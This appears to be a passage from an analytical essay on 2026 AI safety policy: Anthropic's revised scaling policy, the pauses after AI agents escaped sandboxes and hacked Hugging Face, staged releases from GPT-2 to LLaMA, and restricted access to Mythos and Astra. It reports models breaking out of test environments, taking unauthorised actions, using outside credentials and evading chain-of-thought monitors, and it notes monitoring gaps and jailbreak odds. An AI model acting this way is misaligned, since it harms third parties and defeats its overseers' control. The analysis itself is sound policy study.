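Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the experiments ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

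Anthropic also claims some success for the old pledge. To meet the level 3 standard, its staff developed better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The company is judging its own pledge, but the classifiers do exist, and it activated level 3 safeguards even though it was unsure that its models needed them.

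Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), defended the change while expecting some people to be upset. He wrote that it had been easy to think of Anthropic as binding itself to the mast, though the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. "Always" overstates the earlier warning, because the main text of the 2023 policy refers to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state, which is much narrower than a competitor with weak rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause, so readers had good reason to take it that way.

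The most serious objection is that version 3.0 removes the duty to pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest and the pledge matters most. Anthropic also acknowledged that the harmful race it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anybody could see what effect keeping it would have.

However, it is better for a company that expects to break a promise to say so early than to find an excuse later. Anthropic says it rejected the option of keeping the pledge in name by defining the higher levels so weakly that it could always comply. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, under some conditions, to have outside experts review it and publish their findings. Since April the trust has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. The trust and the public may therefore know more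 about a dangerous model than they would have under the old policy, but nothing in the new policy requires the company to stop when they object.

### When a competitor goes ahead

Rival companies had already put similar exceptions in their frameworks. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework, so its clause may change.

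Such clauses let a company loosen its safeguards in response to a competitor's conduct. Because the companies compete with one another, one careless release could allow several of them to do so at once. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger, especially the public announcement, which gives others a chance to dispute the facts, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions.

A small calculation shows when it makes sense to follow rivals instead of pausing alone. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

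1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

If one company stops for the year and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3.0%. This removes about a quarter of the danger, and the company that stopped bears all the losses. Anthropic worries that the others would not carry on as before, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In this example, a pause makes things worse only if it raises the chance for each remaining company by more than a third, from 1% to above about 1.33%. A two-week pause is unlikely to have that effect, but a two-year pause more plausibly could.

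In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to coordinate their pace, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed. Days later, according to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company that stopped alone would still have been competing with Meta.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Most of the pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents got past the barriers around them during tests or training, and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems.

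OpenAI had already carried out a smaller pause by 20 July, when it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026). A few staff had been using a new model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to write new tests.

OpenAI disclosed the larger stop on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks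 and receives rewards for good results.) Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI's second reason for slowing down came from its written framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, concluded that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. A model at that level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so a significant share of the work on Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. The framework therefore slowed work on Astra, but OpenAI did not present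 the two-week pause as a requirement of the framework.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and they found unknown software flaws and several ways to escape them. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

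During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic stopped a narrower range of work. In mid-August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

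| Stop | Trigger | Length | What continued | Did a known written promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The July attack and the finding about Astra | Two weeks for models meant for release; longer for the largest run and some work on Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Not the two-week pause; the framework required stronger safeguards for Astra |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days | Attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems, to find weaknesses | No |
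| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No end date reported | GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release in September | None reported |
| Anthropic's August pause | Apparently, break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks | Training in lower-risk environments | No |

As far as anyone has reported, the companies' managers made all these decisions without an order from a board, the trust or a regulator.

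### Whether the written promises mattered

On one reading, written promises add little, and companies stop when an incident makes stopping easy. OpenAI had a framework with a "Critical" level and Anthropic had just given up its main promise, yet both stopped within weeks of their incidents. The tests written into OpenAI's procedures had missed the failures that led to its July pause. The pauses were also short and mostly covered training and internal use, so the companies could keep selling their existing models.

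Pausing was not entirely cheap. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Axios noted that the two companies might now release models on different timetables as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But after the attack on Hugging Face, continuing was risky too, because a second break-in could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led regulators to step in. A written pledge has to work without that incentive, because it is meant to stop a company before the first break-in.

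The other reading is that the companies were able to stop because the frameworks had led them to prepare the necessary tests and staff. The Astra finding is the best evidence for this. OpenAI had defined the level in advance, its evaluators measured the model against it, and work stopped because of the result, although Astra had harmed nobody. But the finding came less than a month after the attack, when the evaluators had good reason to be cautious, and nobody knows whether they would have reached the same conclusion at a calmer time. Anthropic's classifiers are less visible evidence. If a pledge works well, the company builds its safeguards in time and never has to pause, so the absence of a known training pause under the old policy proves little either way.

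The first reading better explains when the companies stopped, and the second explains part of what they did next. Collingridge's dilemma reappears in the two kinds of trigger. A capability test can warn of danger before any harm occurs, but Anthropic found the results too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. A break-in persuades everyone, but only after it has harmed someone. None of the stops shows that a company will hold back a profitable model for months because of a written promise when nothing has gone wrong.

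A written promise can also settle in advance when work may resume. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could not restart training on a model near the threshold until specified safeguards existed. In September, OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough, and the public learned of the decision three weeks later. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported separately in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

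After the July attack, OpenAI wrote one new rule that resembles the hospital board's on a smaller scale. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause affects only that activity, not the whole company, so a mistaken one does little harm. But the rule depends on the monitoring, and one of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from it.

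## Staged release from GPT-2 to LLaMA

A developer can pause work on a model that only it holds. Once other people have the model, how the developer released it determines what can still be undone. In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps and decides before each step whether to continue. It might publish a small version first and watch how people use it. If they do harm with it, the developer can cancel the remaining steps, but it cannot take back the versions it has already published.

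The arrangement from the earlier calculation, which gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 120 with probability 0.4, can show what staging is worth. Suppose a developer first releases a small version that carries a tenth of the gain or loss. If the full model is harmful, the small version reveals this with probability d, and the developer withholds the rest. If the full model is good, the small version raises a false alarm with probability f. The expected value is

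0.6 × [10 + 90(1 − f)] + 0.4 × [−12 − 108(1 − d)] = 12 + 43.2d − 54f.

With perfect evidence this comes to 55.2, compared with 12 for releasing everything at once. That is still 4.8 less than with perfect foresight, because the small version may do harm before the evidence comes in. If the small version is too weak to show what the large one can do, d is zero and staging gains nothing.

### OpenAI's nine months with GPT-2

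In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text it is given. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email and flood social media with abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The table gives the release dates, along with scores from a Cornell University survey of how credible people found each model's writing.

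| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | No score reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had done so on a large scale. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI admitted it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

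Four research organisations studied the larger GPT-2 models before OpenAI released them to the public. OpenAI's standard agreement barred these partners from sharing a model and required them to send a progress update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each.

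OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's writing with about 95% accuracy, but the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9%. The difference matters because people wrote most of the text online. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people.

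OpenAI published *GPT-2* (2019), a progress report, with the third model on 20 August. It planned to release the largest model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third model changed its mind, but it did not specify how much misuse would be enough. The partners then showed that extremists could use GPT-2 and that detection was unreliable, but OpenAI went ahead, citing the lack of observed misuse and the small rise in credibility from the third model to the fourth. That may have been sensible, but because OpenAI had not fixed a threshold in advance, outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would have stopped the release.

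OpenAI also made that decision alone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Its members could reassure auditors who feared losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Whether the caution was necessary

When OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, The Next Web ran the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). People understandably mocked the delay, since nobody had reported a disaster from the first three versions and a company that calls its product dangerous gets a lot of attention. OpenAI itself thought press coverage of its February announcement had prompted much of the forum discussion about misuse.

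The delay also became less effective over time. OpenAI had published a description of its methods in February, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give the field a test case. In its last months, the staged release was largely practice for releasing more powerful models.

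Still, OpenAI could not have known in February how little misuse it would find, and other researchers went only nine months without the largest version. The delay gave people time to build detectors and study the risks. We would expect little misuse if the model was harmless or if the delay worked, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. The replications are better evidence that staged release helps only while others cannot or will not publish an equivalent model.

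### What a developer keeps by serving a model

GPT-2's staged release controlled when people received a copy of the model, but not what they did with it afterwards. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls this selective disclosure and identifies three problems with it. The developer cannot take back information it has shared, recipients can easily pass it on, and there is usually no way to share just enough of a model to allow only good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the final piece of code that made it produce text, because its answers were often offensive, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online could complete the chatbot.

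Shevlane's alternative, structured access, works like a keycard that opens some rooms in a building without making the visitor their owner. In 2020 OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. It kept the weights on its own computers and let approved customers send requests over the internet. Shevlane describes several powers that a developer keeps this way:

- It can log requests and look for signs of misuse.
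- It can change the rules or the model for everyone at once.
- It can limit how much each customer uses, or reserve some abilities for people it has vetted.
- It can withdraw a harmful ability or cut off a customer.

If a developer does not want a model to diagnose patients, for example, it can refuse customers who plan to use it for diagnosis and close the accounts of those who do so anyway. It does not have to remove medical writing from the training data, which would make the model less useful to a medical historian. If a customer holds the weights, the developer can forbid diagnosis in a licence but cannot see whether the customer obeys, and the customer can retrain the model to remove any built-in refusals.

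Structured access can also be hard to reverse. Somebody may steal the weights or train an imitation on the model's answers, and cutting off access becomes harder once many people rely on the service. But the developer can still close users' accounts, whereas it has no such control over people running published weights.

### What each kind of release can still undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six release options, from a secret model to a fully public one. The table arranges them by what the developer can still reverse.

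| Option | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Everything | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
| Gradual or staged | The steps it has not yet taken | Earlier steps that gave people the weights |
| Hosted, for example on a website | Users' access, the rules and the model itself | Answers people have already received, and imitations trained on them |
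| Served to other software through an interface (API) | The same, plus permission to build products on the model | The same |
| Downloadable | Future downloads from its own site, and copies whose holders agree to delete them | All other copies and the changes people make to them |
| Fully open, including code and training data | Very little | The copies, and knowledge of how to build a similar model |

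The biggest step in a release is from serving a model to letting people download it. Stages can come on either side of that step, since a developer may first admit more users to its own service and only later publish the weights. Stability AI planned this for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision. The developer of a hosted model can revoke an approval later. She warns that gating a downloadable model is unreliable because researchers share things with colleagues, though it still creates some obstacle. Meta gated a downloadable model on a large scale a few weeks after her paper appeared.

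### LLaMA's week of restricted access

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced a family of four language models on 24 February. Meta offered the weights to academics, industrial research laboratories and people in government and civil society, under a licence that forbade commercial use. It considered each application separately. Meta wanted outsiders to study problems such as bias and false statements, which is difficult without looking inside a model.

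On 3 March, seven days later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no single server for Meta to shut down. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

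Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. According to Fortune (2023), it also said it would not end its open research. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files included a code that could identify the leaker, yet the download was still available days later. The code might help Meta punish the leaker and deter others, but it could not undo the leak.

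Meta (2023) then tried copyright law, asking GitHub, a site for sharing code, in a notice of 20 March to remove material connected with the leak. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, most of them apparently copies of a single original. Meta also sent a request to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *Legal issue(s)*, the Hugging Face staff member osanseviero asked both sides to respond in public. These requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites but did not affect copies on private computers.

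On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, raised the question of prevention in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered an API instead. They complained that Meta appeared not to have assessed the risk of a leak properly. They also noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

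Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it offline soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. They could close their own demonstration, but neither they nor Meta could withdraw LLaMA, because other people already had copies of its weights.

### Why approving each recipient did not work

Meta's method depended on every recipient keeping the files secure. If 500 people receive the weights and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

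1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

These numbers are invented, since Meta has not said how many people it approved. For a group of four, such as OpenAI's partners on GPT-2, the same formula gives a risk of only 2%. Better vetting would help Meta, but lowering the risk for 500 people to 2% would require recipients more than a hundred times as reliable. If the same 500 people had used LLaMA through Meta's servers, a dishonest user could have caused trouble only through their own account, which Meta could then have closed.

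After the leak, requiring approval also restricted the wrong people. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because many ordinary people would respect the licence or lack the skill to use a leaked model, while anyone with bad intentions could get it. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI also worried about trust, because companies might now share less with academics.

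How much harm followed is less clear. One security researcher predicted waves of personalised spam. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long warned of malicious uses of language models but that there seemed to be no documented cases. The largest version also needed hardware that most people did not own. LLaMA is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model within a week, but much weaker evidence that this loss was a disaster.

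### The argument that open weights protect reversibility

The senators who criticised Meta also accepted much of the case for openness. With access to a model's weights, outside researchers can find flaws that the developer missed, and smaller firms can compete with the few companies that can afford to train large models. Solaiman adds that when those companies keep their models closed, they decide how the models behave for people worldwide, many of whom have different values.

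Reversibility is also an argument for releasing weights. Suppose the hospital's queueing system runs on a model that one company serves. The company can raise its price, change the model overnight or close the service, and the hospital has no say. If the hospital holds the weights, it can keep the exact version that its radiologist checked, move it to another supplier's computers or go back to last year's version. If thousands of hospitals, schools and tax offices build their work around the same company, the country's dependence on it may take years and a great deal of money to undo, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

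On this view, only the developer can reverse a release under structured access. Customers may regard being cut off as the mistake they need protection from. Published weights remain available even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes owner or comes under government pressure. This permanence can be valuable for the same reason it is valuable to make a good safeguard hard to repeal.

Shevlane's partial answer is that governments could regulate who gets access, and an independent organisation could host models from many developers under common rules. He also doubts that sharing a model shares power. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, who have the authority to use them. Similarly, anyone can use an open model freely, but this gives them no say over how others use it.

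That answers the claim about power better than the claim about dependence. The hospital wants its queue to keep working, not to govern other people's use of AI. But it could get much of that protection without the weights being public. For example, it could pay the developer to deposit a copy with a third party, who would run the model if the developer closed the service, or it could keep a second supplier ready. These measures cost money, as running an open model would, and a small clinic may be unable to afford any of these options.

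The two kinds of irreversibility also differ in degree. A country can leave a dominant supplier if it spends enough, but no amount of money will recover every copy of a published model. Dependence may still be the larger danger with a modest model, because dependence is common and a copy does little harm. With a model that could help someone attack a power grid, a single copy in the wrong hands may matter more than all the inconvenience of relying on one company. In 2026, the developers of the strongest hacking models kept the weights private and also limited who could use the models.

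### Correcting a model after publication

Developers can still make some corrections after publishing a model's weights. If an open model gives dangerous advice about medicines, its developer can publish a better version, and most clinics will switch because they want good advice. A fraudster who likes the old version because it writes convincing begging letters will keep it. Corrections therefore work fairly well against accidental harm and badly against deliberate misuse, so q in the earlier formula may be high for the first and close to zero for the second.

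Developers can also use their licences to restrict models they have released. Techyon reports that, in a later dispute over Meta's Llama models, the Heretic Free Software Project received a legal notice from a company acting for Meta and removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled. AI Productivity adds that the full legal claims are not public, but that Llama's licence restricts some uses even though anyone may download the models. A legal notice can evidently lead a known project to remove its copies if it chooses to comply. Neither account suggests that Meta recovered copies others had already downloaded, so Meta was in much the same position as in March 2023.

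Because these corrections work unevenly, developers have reason to serve a model first and publish its weights later, if at all. A developer that starts with structured access can still publish the weights after a year of watching how people use the model, but it cannot undo publication. However, a company earning money from its service may put off publishing indefinitely. It could make publication the default by promising to release the weights after, say, two years unless an outside body found a specific danger. The company could still drop that promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, unless a third party already held the weights and had the authority to publish them.

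## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used structured access for their strongest hacking models, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Both companies offered the full hacking abilities to a limited number of defenders (people who find and repair security flaws) and gave everyone else a version with those abilities blocked. They wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had equally good tools. The time this gives defenders depends on how soon another developer publishes a model of similar ability.

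### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, so defenders needed a head start. Anthropic also lacked safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous answers.

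Project Glasswing, the programme for these defenders, began with eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic restricted them to defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source software for flaws, and expected them to share what they learned where they could. It covered up to $100 million of their usage costs and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

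Anthropic set no end date for the restrictions on Mythos Preview. It did not plan to release that model to everyone, but hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Access would stay narrow by default until Anthropic chose to widen it. In its announcement, Anthropic did not name any test that the safeguards would have to pass before a wider release.

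By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Many also used the model to write repairs and to check new code before releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was now confirming each flaw, telling the people responsible for the software and getting it repaired. Repairing 10,000 flaws in four months would take more than 80 repairs a day, while the model kept finding others. Users must then install each repair, and until they do, attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw on their machines.

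On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some in fields the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### How Fable 5 reached the public

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. On the same day it gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable runs with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on its answers. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic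 reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security engineers would encounter the classifiers far more often than a company using Fable for help with its accounts.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it called its safeguards robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable then because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

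The two statements may be compatible. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it admitted that Fable's were stricter than ideal and blocked some harmless requests. It had apparently decided it could do without precision for the time being. But it had not said so beforehand, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would have delayed the release, much as with GPT-2.

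In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of requests, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short first trial. Anthropic released Fable anyway because it thought nobody could rule out such methods completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect and stop them before people used them widely. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. The case for releasing Fable therefore depended partly on Anthropic's ability to correct the release afterwards.

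The US government forced a suspension of both models in June, but the difference in access between them has otherwise lasted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, states that Fable is still available to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that apply. But Anthropic has relaxed the terms for both models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust.

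On 6 October, Anthropic began letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Since November, its Enterprise customers have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, without applying, through Claude Security, which searches code for flaws. Presumably they get the model's findings but can't direct it at somebody else's system.

### Astra's release in tiers

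OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to qualify. OpenAI itself also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

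Two days later OpenAI began the general release. It limited advanced security work first to testers and then to members of Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives almost the same reason that Anthropic gave in April: trusted defenders should have these abilities before attackers use them at scale. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers a general model without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers a specialised model that can also check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

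| Who | What they can use | When |
|---|---|---|
| General users | Astra, with safeguards against harmful hacking requests | From 3 September |
| A small group of testers | Astra for advanced security work | At launch |
| Daybreak Blue customers | Astra for advanced security work | After the testers |
| Selected Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work | From 5 November |
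| All other Daybreak Red customers | GPT-6 Cyber | Planned |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical and outperforms Astra on most security tasks. In November, OpenAI therefore gave a few customers a stronger tool and left the wider release for later.

In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is

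1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI backs up the model's own refusals with classifiers. But the calculation suggests why OpenAI also monitors accounts over time and applies stricter limits to users it considers high risk.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

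Choosing customers carefully protects only against malicious users. OpenAI also warned that the model itself might take harmful actions nobody had authorised, which could happen even with an honest customer. Anthropic tested its models for this in a deliberately weakened test environment, using tasks most of which they could solve only by escaping from it. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The trusted partners who received Mythos 5 in June therefore had a model much more prone to overstepping than November's Mythos 5.2.

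### Who could narrow access again

Anthropic and OpenAI can each narrow access within hours, but neither specified in its release announcement a finding that would oblige it to do so. Both left the decision to their own judgement, whereas the hospital board set a written trigger of five delayed scans.

Most of the evidence would also come from the companies. Anthropic has 30 days of records, and OpenAI runs automatic monitoring and has a team on call day and night to investigate new jailbreaks. Outside testers provide some evidence too. The UK institute and METR both examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release.

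This information has gaps. Some security customers already had agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says eligible ones can keep those terms until a new monitoring system is ready. Some people with access to the least restricted model may therefore leave the fewest records. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to misbehave, and in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor.

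The US government has shown that it can compel a developer to withdraw access. On 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government could presumably try the same with Astra. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government only asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

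The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's framework permits it, while Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they elect. Partners and the public have no comparable power. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects such as Glasswing. Such a body would change who decides only if it also had authority over access.

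### How much time the restrictions bought

The public waited 63 days for Fable 5. In mid-November, more than seven months after the first announcement, the public still could not use Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it released the general version 27 days later. Astra's advanced security features were still restricted in November. If the safeguards worked, defenders kept their head start even after the releases of Fable and the general version of Astra.

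The head start ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because attackers can then remove that model's refusals and use it instead of Mythos or Astra. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two leading Chinese models. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between 7 August and 7 November.

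The table shows how long each group of defenders would then have had to find and repair flaws.

| Group | Access from | Head start with a 4-month lag | Head start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 122 days | 214 days |
| Partners added in June | 2 June | 66 days | 158 days |
| New applicants to the three-level programme | 6 October | None (60 days late) | 32 days |
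| Enterprise customers using Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security | 9 November | None (94 days late) | None (2 days late) |

People in the last two groups could still use weaker models to look for flaws in the meantime, but an organisation that waited until October for the stronger tools may have had no head start.

The usual lag may not apply to Mythos. Anthropic considered the model a leap in hacking ability, and a leap could take longer to copy. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, though the first could appear much sooner. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, since competitors cannot train an imitation on answers they never see. Fable 5 made some of those answers available, so one of its classifiers screens for attempts to train on them.

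However, attackers may not need an equally capable model, because a weaker one that always answers can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage because of Daybreak Blue's limits, while attackers use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Those models do not necessarily match Astra.

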